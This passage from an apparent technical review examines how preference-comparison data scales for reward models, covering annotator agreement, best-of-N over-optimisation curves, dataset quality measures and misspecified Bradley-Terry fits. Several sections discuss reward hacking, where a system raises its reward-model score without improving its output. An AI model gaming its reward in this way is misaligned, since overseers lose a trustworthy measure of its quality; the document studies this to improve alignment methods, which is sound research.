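The ceiling equals the agreement rate A if annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and it reaches its upper limit if all pairs are equally contested. Shen, Sharma and Qin cite 73% agreement between annotators who judged responses to general instructions, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. The researchers in the summarisation project also agreed 73% of the time, though with a standard error of 4 points.

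This explains an odd result from Bai and colleagues. Their researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, yet the formula gives reward models an accuracy of up to 72% on crowdworkers' labels. The models scored higher because they were predicting the typical choice of the population that trained them, not because they were better judges than people. The 63% compares individuals from two populations, which may also have had different standards, so it is only a lower limit on the best accuracy a model could reach on crowdworkers' labels.

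The ceiling on accuracy also depends on which comparisons developers keep. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. This removes many near-ties, which raises the attainable accuracy without improving the reward model. They also found that accuracy falls when both responses have high scores, partly because such responses are harder to tell apart. So as AI systems improve, a reward model may score lower on new comparisons even if it is as good as before.

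Shen, Sharma and Qin cite another early result from the developers of Llama 2, who found that accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million comparisons. But a result from a single project doesn't show how much more accuracy would improve with further comparisons.

### Fifteen million pairs from public votes

Nobody has published a study with 15 million purpose-made human comparisons, which would be very expensive. For *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead used votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They drew two answers to each question at random and treated the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. These labels reflect human judgement, but people voted on each answer separately and didn't have to choose between the two. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs, using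 each pair once.

They then measured logistic loss on 12 test sets from other sources. The results depended heavily on what a test set was testing.

Three of the sets are adversarial: the rejected answer is well written but contains an inserted error, misses the question or is incomplete. For all three model sizes, loss on each of these sets fell as a power law in the number of training pairs.

Six test sets, covering coding, mathematics, scientific and general knowledge, and instruction following, have objectively correct answers. With more data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on one coding set and on instruction following, but its loss rose on harder sets such as GPQA, which contains science questions. The 72-billion model improved on all six. On these sets, the benefit of more data of this kind depends on model size,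 whereas the Bai formula simply adds the effects of data and model size.

The remaining three sets record the subjective preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), trained annotators, and GPT-4, respectively. Loss on these sets soon levelled off or rose at every model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's results differed clearly from those of the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, which were similar to each other.

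Label noise explains part of this difference because it limits how far loss can fall. The correct answer to a mathematics problem is fixed, so its label has almost no noise and loss can keep falling towards zero. Annotators disagree more about subjective pairs, so loss has less room to fall. This limit can flatten the loss curve but can't make it rise. Rising loss means that the model is becoming too confident or is learning preferences the test annotators don't share.

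Wang and colleagues found evidence of the second. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while some test annotators still favoured long, heavily formatted answers. The team corrected for this by adding length and formatting to the prediction, with weights fitted to each test set. The 72-billion-parameter model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on two of the three subjective sets. The correction also rescaled the scores, which would have removed simple overconfidence, but more training data still did not help. Wang and colleagues do not settle why, but they suspect further conflicts between what StackExchange voters reward and what the annotators want.

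An experiment in which the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 answers supports the idea of a conflict. Its results on the Arena Hard benchmark, whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, improved up to 10 million training pairs. Its results on AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instruction and favours longer answers, peaked at 600,000 pairs.

The same study suggests why data helps so slowly. In most validation pairs, the longer answer had more votes, and the model ranked 82% of those pairs correctly early in training. When the shorter answer had more votes, accuracy started at 57% and improved roughly with the logarithm of the data. The model learned a crude rule almost at once, then slowly learned the exceptions. The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which a smooth scaling law would not have predicted. The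 study interprets the drop as the model discovering a better representation, but it describes only one such event.

### How far other data can replace comparisons

Wang and colleagues also trained their models further on three smaller datasets, using ordinary reward-model training. The table gives the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model after this second stage, without and with the earlier training on 15 million vote pairs. One column shows results on a maths test with objectively correct answers, and the other uses the Chatbot Arena choices, corrected for style.

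| Second-stage dataset | Pairs | Maths, without → with votes | Human choices, without → with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 69.9% → 77.2% | 64.8% → 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 72.8% → 78.2% | 65.1% → 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 79.4% → 83.0% | 68.1% → 68.9% |

Using 7,000 pairs with the votes gave better results on both tests than using 100,000 pairs without them. The benefit shrank as the second dataset grew, and with 800,000 pairs it was below one point on human choices. The paper's gains of "5%" or "10%" are relative, so the largest improvement in the table, 7.2 points, is given as 10.3%.

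The three datasets differ in quality and in who or what labeled them, as well as in size, so comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of size. Trained people annotated HelpSteer2, while a language model labeled UltraFeedback. Moving from the smallest dataset to the largest, which has about a hundred times as many pairs, added only 3.4 points on human choices. Moving from 7 to 72 billion parameters added 1.4 to 2.0 points, or about half a point per doubling. That is close to the gains per doubling of parameters reported in WebGPT and by Bai and colleagues, although the base models here are several years newer.

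Other recent work tries to reduce the need for comparisons by using more of what a pretrained model has already learned. A generative reward model gives its verdict as text, or as the probability of a particular next word, so it doesn't have to learn a new output layer from scratch. *CDRRM* (2026) uses two models, one to write a list of criteria for judging the answers and one to apply it. Training the first model on 1,000 examples gave an average benchmark score of 85.6, and 12,000 examples raised it only to 86.0. The second model improved up to 3,000 examples, then levelled off through the remaining tests, which went up to 20,000. *CDRRM* argues that explicit criteria make the task much easier to learn. The benchmark may also have left little room for improvement, so the plateau doesn't show that further comparisons would be useless on harder cases.

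*RewardDance* (2025) applies the generative approach to images and video. It reports that enlarging the reward model from 1 to 26 billion parameters consistently improved the generated output and reduced reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without improving its output. This is evidence that size matters outside text, but the results concern output quality and give no exponent for the number of comparisons.

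*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* uses no human labels and builds its training pairs from the beginnings and endings of web documents. Training on 11 million tokens (word fragments) of mostly mathematical text raised average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points and accuracy on mathematics by up to 16.1 points. The WorldPM pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, or 2,000 per pair, so 11 million tokens would be only about 5,500 such pairs. The paper describes this work as a pilot study, and its largest gains, like those from StackExchange votes, are in an area with objectively correct answers. These methods seem to replace human comparisons best in areas where judging an answer depends little on people's preferences.

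### When equal numbers of pairs are worth different amounts

All the scaling laws above treat comparisons as interchangeable. Before choosing StackExchange, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Accuracy on the first RewardBench was 84.4% with StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, even though most of the test was not about mathematics. If each doubling of the data adds 1 or 2 points, closing the 7-point gap with more Reddit data would take many times as many pairs, if it is possible at all.

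Collecting more data without selecting it has not closed such gaps. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports training a separate reward model, in the same way, on nearly every popular open preference dataset, and another on all of them combined. None did better than the model trained on the paper's own curated mixture.

Shen, Sharma and Qin proposed three ways to compare datasets and tried them on four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs: HH-RLHF (from the Bai project), UltraFeedback, a set of Chatbot Arena choices, and SafeRLHF.

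The first measure, effective sample size, compares what a model learns from a fraction of a dataset with what it learns from the whole. If a tenth of the pairs gives nearly the same accuracy, most of the others are redundant for that purpose, and the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of pairs. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, SafeRLHF had the largest average gains, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling of the data, depending on the model. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score, and 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The paper recommends that anyone releasing a dataset report how much the whole of it adds over the first 10% to 25%.

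The second measure is robustness to label noise, tested by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. Performance hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the pairs were swapped. At 30%, models trained on UltraFeedback kept 93% to 95% of their original accuracy, and those trained on HH-RLHF kept 79% to 93%.

This robustness follows from how slowly accuracy changes with the amount of data. If each label has a 30% chance of being swapped, an answer that 70% of people prefer still wins 58% of the time, so enough labels would recover the same ranking. But swapping shrinks every preference to 40% of its distance from an even split, so each label carries at most 0.4², or 16%, of its former Fisher information. This does at least as much damage as discarding 84% of the labels, or halving the dataset 2.6 times. At 1 to 2 points of accuracy per halving, the expected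 loss is about 3 to 5 points. A model that starts at 70% and keeps 93% to 95% of its accuracy loses 3.5 to 5 points.

Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its original value can also make a poor dataset look robust. A model that started at 65% would keep 77% of its accuracy even if noise reduced it to guessing, which gives 50%. The lowest figure for HH-RLHF, 78.9% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, may therefore mean that almost all the useful signal was gone. The predicted probabilities are more informative. They moved towards 50% as noise was added, and moved faster for HH-RLHF and the Chatbot Arena data than for the other two datasets. The paper interprets this as a sign that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with.

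Label noise can lower one measure of error while raising another. On UltraFeedback, swapping 30% of the labels cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was overconfident, and the noise lowered its confidence.

The third measure, information content, uses a separate language model to estimate how similar the two answers in each pair are. HH-RLHF has many more pairs with near-identical answers than UltraFeedback. Such pairs should carry little Fisher information, so training on pairs with dissimilar answers should help. In a comparison with equal numbers of randomly drawn pairs, the dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy for the model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with 1 billion or more. One possible reason is that answers with similar wording can still have very different features inside a larger model, which can detect a small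 but decisive change such as a wrong number. Choosing informative pairs for such a model would then require a measure based on its own features.

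## How does more comparison data turn into better selected answers?

A reward model with a low average error can still select poor answers. As selection on an imperfect score gets stronger, the winner is more often an answer that the model scored too high. More comparisons reduce this problem, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues proposed a law in September 2026 in which the gain in true reward grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

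### How selection finds the errors

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, so selection is stronger when N is larger. Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers to a prompt exactly right, but scores the rest, which are of ordinary quality, above all the others. This model orders 99.9% of pairs correctly, yet a large enough N removes the whole gain from selection, because the N answers will almost certainly include an overrated one.

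| Answers drawn, N | KL divergence, K | True reward with perfect scores | True reward with the flawed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.85 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, in which case an overrated answer is always selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

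The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence K measures how far selection has moved the system from its starting policy. It is the average of log(p_new/p_old) over the new policy's answers, where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and starting policies give an answer. A KL budget is an upper limit on K. For best-of-N, researchers usually use K = log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound. The true value can be lower. For example, if the starting policy always gives the same answer, selection doesn't change it, so K is 0.

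### The curves fitted in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward rises and falls as selection gets harder. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward. The team trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimised against them, and graded the results with the gold model. Two curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

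best-of-N: gain = α√K − βK

reinforcement learning: gain = α√K − β√K·log √K

Here α describes the initial improvement and β describes over-optimisation, the loss of true reward from optimising the score too far. The best-of-N curve peaks at √K = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles the maximum gain, but reaching it takes four times the KL divergence. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

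Simple random noise can't explain the fall. If a score is the true reward plus independent normal noise with the same variance, selecting harder raises the true reward, on average, by half as much as it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

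With 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models had smaller β, and the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of model size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so a larger reward model helped mostly by allowing longer optimisation against it. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same K. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar gain, so a KL limit that suits one method does not suit the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

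More comparisons gave higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues wrote that the dependence of α and β on data size was "not as cleanly described" as their dependence on model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once did not increase gold reward, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered the validation loss from 0.686 to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss select equally good answers, whether they reached that loss through model size or more data.

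One of their examples shows a limitation of using a gold model. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one the small reward model scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was nonsense about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model thus gave a wrong answer a higher score than the right one, which is counted as an improvement when gold scores are taken as the truth.

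### How the best N depends on the error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain theoretically why N can be too large. Let ε² be the average squared error of the scores over the starting policy's answers, and let C measure how rarely that policy produces the good answers one hopes to find. Up to constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true reward is at most

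C/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term falls as N grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term rises because more draws also produce more answers that the model scores very inaccurately. The best N is proportional to ε^(−2/3), which gives a shortfall of order ε^(2/3).

In the linear theory, ε falls as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so eight times as many comparisons justify doubling N and halve the bound on the shortfall. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot improve on ε^(2/3) in general. They also give a pessimistic selection rule, which limits how much more likely any answer can become, and prove that its shortfall is of order ε. With that rule, four times as many comparisons halve the bound. How quickly selected answers improve with more comparisons therefore depends on how developers use the scores as well as on how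 they collect the labels.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic rule avoided the fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall on GSM8K with several reward models. Its method subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each score before selecting an answer, and accuracy then keeps improving as N grows.

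Without such a correction, a developer has to measure which N works best. Khalaf and colleagues do this with a sample of answers whose true rewards are known. They rely on a theorem that true reward has at most one peak or trough as N grows. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it fails in some cases. Suppose the only good answers are those with scores between the 80th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 27% of the time at N = 6, 1% at N = 50 and 63% at N = 10,000. A single peak is guaranteed if true reward rises and then falls as the score increases.

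### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues ask how much true reward a given number of comparisons, M, can support, however one fits the reward model. Their model treats selection as a choice among many possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Developers choose M pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and people label them. The starting policy ignores rewards, so its average reward is μ. A policy that has seen the labels, and stays within a KL budget K of the starting policy, can then gain at most

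σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity in the minimum. The first uses a standard inequality that limits how far a change of policy can raise an average. If R is the reward of an answer that the starting policy picks, then for any t > 0

t·gain ≤ K + log E[e^(t(R−μ))] ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

The last step holds because R is normally distributed. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). This explains the √K in the early part of the curves Gao and colleagues fitted.

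The second half counts answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore at most the expected value of Z, the largest excess R − μ among the relevant compared answers, or zero if none is above average. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

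e^(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms gives the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t finishes the proof.

The second half doesn't depend on the labels being comparisons. The limit would be the same if people reported the exact reward of every answer they saw, because it comes from the number of answers people have examined. So better labels can bring a developer closer to the limit, but they can't raise it.

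*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar model but measures data by how much information it carries about the true reward. M labels of one bit each carry at most M bits. Under the paper's conditions, a very capable system that optimises a learned reward containing too little of this information does worse than a policy chosen without any, but limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes. Aouad and colleagues treat the amount of data and the strength of optimisation as separate variables, so they can study how the two should grow together.

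### Comparing every pair

A simple design comes within a constant factor of the limit. Developers pick about √(2M) answers and compare each pair once, as in a round-robin tournament. If the labels are noiseless, this reveals the complete order of those answers. For each prompt, the policy takes a random sample of at most e^K of the relevant ones and returns the highest-ranked. This uses at most K of the KL budget, and for large budgets the gain approaches

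σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

When the amount of comparison data limits the gain, the square root inside the logarithm halves the logarithm's value, so the gain approaches 1/√2, or about 71%, of the upper bound. The table shows gains in standard deviations of true reward when every answer is relevant (p = 1) and the KL budget is too large to limit them.

| Comparisons, M | Answers in the round robin | Gain from the best of them | Upper bound |
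|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 34 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 12,000 | 154 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 300,000 | 774 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, raises the gain by about half.

With noisy Bradley-Terry labels, the design ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Aouad and colleagues prove that the reward lost to noise tends to zero as M grows, so the law has the same form as without noise. Their bound on this loss is very loose. If one standard deviation of reward corresponds to a Bradley-Terry difference of 1, it takes more than about 10^70 comparisons for the bound to drop below one standard deviation. The real loss should be far smaller. In the round robin with 774 answers, the win rate of an answer 3 standard deviations above average determines its reward to within about 0.15 standard deviations.

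### The experiment

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 in the gold-model experiment described earlier, using three sizes of reward model. They increased M by adding prompts while keeping the number of pairs per prompt fixed, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts. They then selected answers to 128 new prompts, drawing N answers for each, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward across the values of N. They also tried exponential tilting, which favours high-scoring answers by weighting each one by the exponential of its score. An ideal form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning would weight answers in the same way.

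In each setting, they fitted a + b·f(M) to the results of ten models, with four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Reward model | Labels | Selection | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
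| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less well. With noisy labels, log M fits slightly better for the smallest model under both selection methods. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favour √log M for the two larger models. For the smallest model, the tests show no significant difference in any of the four settings.

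This is unsurprising, because √log M and log M have almost the same shape over this range. If the two curves agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Beyond 300,000, they diverge slowly. Increasing to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of that rise under √log M and 74% under log M.

The experiment did not test the main alternative, a gain that levels off. Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards, so the gain must level off, and the remaining shortfall can shrink as a power of M. Aouad and colleagues assume normally distributed rewards, which have no maximum, so there is always a better answer to find. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the task. An answer to an arithmetic problem can't be better than correct, while an essay can perhaps always be improved. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold rewards for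 four prompts and found that they were not normally distributed. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, and selection depends on the tail of good answers.

The experiment also departs from the theory, in which a policy gains nothing from answers that nobody has compared. Every answer to the test prompts was new, so the whole gain came from what the reward models had learned about other prompts. The parameter p is meant to represent this kind of transfer, but the theory does not derive p or show that it stays constant as M grows. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than the explanation behind it. And since a gold model supplied all the labels, the experiment does not show whether the formula holds for human preferences.

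### How large a KL budget the data can support

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget K near log(pM). A smaller budget does not make full use of the comparisons, and they warn that the policy may over-optimise with a larger one.

Only the first half of this advice follows from their theorem. They score each answer by its expected true reward given the labels. A policy that maximises this score can't lose true reward when its budget grows, so the gain levels off without falling. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured happens because a fitted neural network can score some answers too high, and the theorem doesn't describe how those errors shrink with more data.

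For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so a budget of log(pM) means that N should grow in proportion to M. The round-robin design can only use an N proportional to √M, and the bound from Huang and colleagues suggests M^(1/3). K grows with the logarithm of M in all three cases, but with a hundred times as many comparisons, N would grow 100-fold, 10-fold or about 5-fold, respectively. The experiment tests the height of the peak in gold reward but not the N at which it occurs, so it doesn't settle which rate is right. Since p is also unknown, developers still need to find the best N using answers with trusted labels, and to check it again when the dataset has grown a lot.

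The theorem also requires that the pairs be chosen without knowledge of the rewards. It therefore does not cover adaptive querying, such as a knockout tournament in which only winners are compared again. It also does not cover collecting new comparisons on answers from a partly trained policy. Gao and colleagues calculated how much collecting these new comparisons might help in reinforcement learning. If developers retrain the reward model in k evenly spaced rounds, and α and β stay the same in each, the final gain rises by β√K·log k. They did not test this, and they expected the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

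## What if we do not know how people produce their answers?

A Bradley-Terry fit converges with more comparisons even if people don't choose as the model assumes. In that case, though, it may converge to a reward function that ranks some answers incorrectly. Collecting more comparisons would then reduce the sampling error but not correct those rankings.

The assumption about how people choose between answers can fail because the link function isn't logistic, because annotators want different things, or because they don't notice how two answers differ and choose out of habit.

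### An unknown link function

Suppose all annotators share one reward function but pick an answer at random on a fifth of queries. Overall, they choose the first answer with probability 0.1 + 0.8σ(z), where z is the reward difference. This probability never exceeds 90%, so a Bradley-Terry fit underestimates large differences the most.

Suppose four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, have true rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and developers compare only three of the six pairs.

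| Pair | True difference | Share choosing the better answer | Difference that Bradley-Terry infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 4 | 88.6% | 2.05 |
| C and D | 2 | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| B and C | 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 |

The fit reproduces all three shares exactly, but it wrongly ranks B above A, placing B 2.19 above D and A only 2.05 above D. If developers compared all six pairs equally often, the fit would get the order right. It would then rank answers by their average win rate, and better answers win more often under any rising curve that is the same for every pair.

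Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how to learn from comparisons without knowing the curve. Suppose a candidate reward function explains the choices as well as the true one does. The true reward differences must be a non-decreasing function m of the candidate's differences. Under either function, the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Therefore m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), so m must be a straight line through zero. Comparisons therefore determine the reward up to its scale and a constant for each prompt.

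The argument requires comparisons of all three pairs within some sets of three answers, with a rich enough range of differences. The table has no such set, so we cannot recover the curve from its data. The unknown scale doesn't matter if developers train the policy with a fixed KL budget, but it does if they fix the strength of the KL penalty, because doubling every reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty.

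One of Kallus's methods finds the best-fitting rising curve for each candidate policy. It converges to the right policy, but the proof gives no convergence rate, and the loss can be hard to minimise. Another method estimates the curve by regressing the labels on the candidate's reward differences, which makes the result much less sensitive to small errors in the curve. Kallus proves rates for this method and tests the approach on synthetic data and a small language-model task, as a proof of concept. The theory assumes one reward function and one curve for all pairs.

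### Annotators who want different things

Suppose one third of annotators have a reward difference of +6 in favour of A over B, while the other two thirds have a difference of −2. The mean difference is +0.67, so A is better on average. If each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, the share of comparisons that A wins is

⅓·σ(6) + ⅔·σ(−2) = ⅓·0.998 + ⅔·0.119 ≈ 0.412.

A is preferred in 41.2% of the pooled labels, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts A's reward below B's, with a difference of log(0.412/0.588) = −0.36. With 10,000 labels, the 95% interval for A's share would be about 40.2% to 42.2%, and collecting more would only make the developer more certain that B is better.

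This happens because once someone strongly prefers an answer, strengthening that preference barely changes how often they choose it. If the minority's difference were +60 instead of +6, the mean would rise to +18.7, but A's share would only rise from 41.2% to 41.3%. A population in which everyone had a difference of −0.36 would also choose A 41.2% of the time. No method can tell these populations apart using only anonymous labels on this pair.

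In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions. They prove more generally that when developers compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In their example, a college-admissions assistant learns mostly from high-income students, who prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant therefore leaves the grant out, although mentioning it would greatly help a minority and only slightly inconvenience the rest.

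Ranking answers by Borda count gives the same order as ranking them by mean reward if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher mean in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the mean rewards from comparisons, even with unlimited labels on every pair.

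The mean may not be the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count gives those preferences less weight than the mean does. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, favour the mean. They show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives the same order for every set of rewards consistent with their choices.

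But the mean requires a common scale. Under the model with a consistency parameter β, the minority's labels would look the same if their true difference were +2 and they chose three times as consistently as the majority. The mean difference would then be −0.67, so B would be better. Labels can't distinguish these two cases, even when they identify the annotator. Liu and colleagues accordingly consider the choice of target (an average, a subgroup's reward, a personal reward or a robust compromise) the central statistical question about differing annotators.

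### What a misspecified fit converges to

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe what a Bradley-Terry fit converges to with unlimited data, whatever the source of the labels. The fit minimises the average excess loss, weighting each pair by how often developers compare it. If some scalar reward reproduces all the preference probabilities, the weights don't matter as long as the comparisons connect the answers. Otherwise, the fit can't match every probability, and it gives more weight to the pairs that appear more often.

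Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a small change to these weights reverses a ranking. Two equally common types of annotator judge three answers.

| Answer | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second answer beats the first 50.2% of the time, but the first beats the third 57% of the time and the second beats the third only 52% of the time. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, the fit ranks the second above the first. Raising that share to 4% reverses the ranking, even with infinite data.

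In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered the choice probabilities so that no scalar reward could reproduce them, without changing the reward that the fit should converge to. Between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, the typical error relative to that reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas it fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points when Bradley-Terry was correct. A scaling law fitted to loss would include the error that more comparisons cannot remove in its floor, where it would be indistinguishable from label noise.

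They also show that a scalar reward can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if developers draw the chosen and rejected answers for each prompt independently from two sources. That reward is log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ is the probability that the source of chosen answers produces a given answer and p₋ is the same probability for the source of rejected answers. Bradley-Terry is therefore suspect when someone made one answer by editing the other, because the two aren't independent. Even a reward that fits perfectly may not measure quality. If a strong model writes every chosen answer and a weak model every rejected one, the reward measures how much more likely the strong model is to produce an answer than the weak one.

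How quickly the fit orders new pairs correctly depends on the margins of those pairs, as in the linear theory, and on connectivity. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs constrain the rewards of the test answers. To calculate it, we take two candidate reward functions and divide their average squared disagreement on the compared pairs by the variance of their disagreement on test answers. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over any two candidates. It is zero if two candidates can agree on every compared pair but rank test answers differently. When each item has a separate score, connectivity reduces to the graph eigenvalue λ₂ from earlier.

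When the true reward is in the fitted class, the bound on accuracy has the form

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with margin at least k) − D·c(n)/(k²·connectivity)

for every k > 0, where D is a constant and c(n) falls as comparisons are added. Halving k quadruples the second term, so orderings that depend on small margins need far more data.

Pukdee and colleagues then trained four linear reward models on fixed Llama features, each using 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. They tested all four on UltraFeedback prompts labelled by a gold reward model.

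| Training dataset | Learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity may explain why SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins. But SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test prompts. Four datasets are too few to separate these influences. In simulations, choosing pairs for higher connectivity raised accuracy only when margins were already large.

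### What it costs to tell annotators apart

Extra labels from anonymous people only make the estimate of A's 41% share more precise. Repeated labels are more useful if they come from the same person. In the example with +6 and −2, a person asked twice about the same pair would give the same answer 86% of the time. If everyone had a difference of −0.36, this would happen only 52% of the time. The calculation assumes that people judge the pair afresh each time, but annotators may remember their first answer. The second label also uses money that could have paid for a new query.

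Shirali and colleagues use two comparisons by the same user to make a first-order correction for differences between people. The correction needs little information about annotators but is only approximate. Rankings of three or more answers also record several judgements by one person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 survey, cites a proof that such rankings are necessary to identify hidden types of annotator. For example, if half of people rank three answers ABC and half rank them CBA, full rankings would reveal the two groups, but every pair would split 50/50, just as it would if everyone chose at random.

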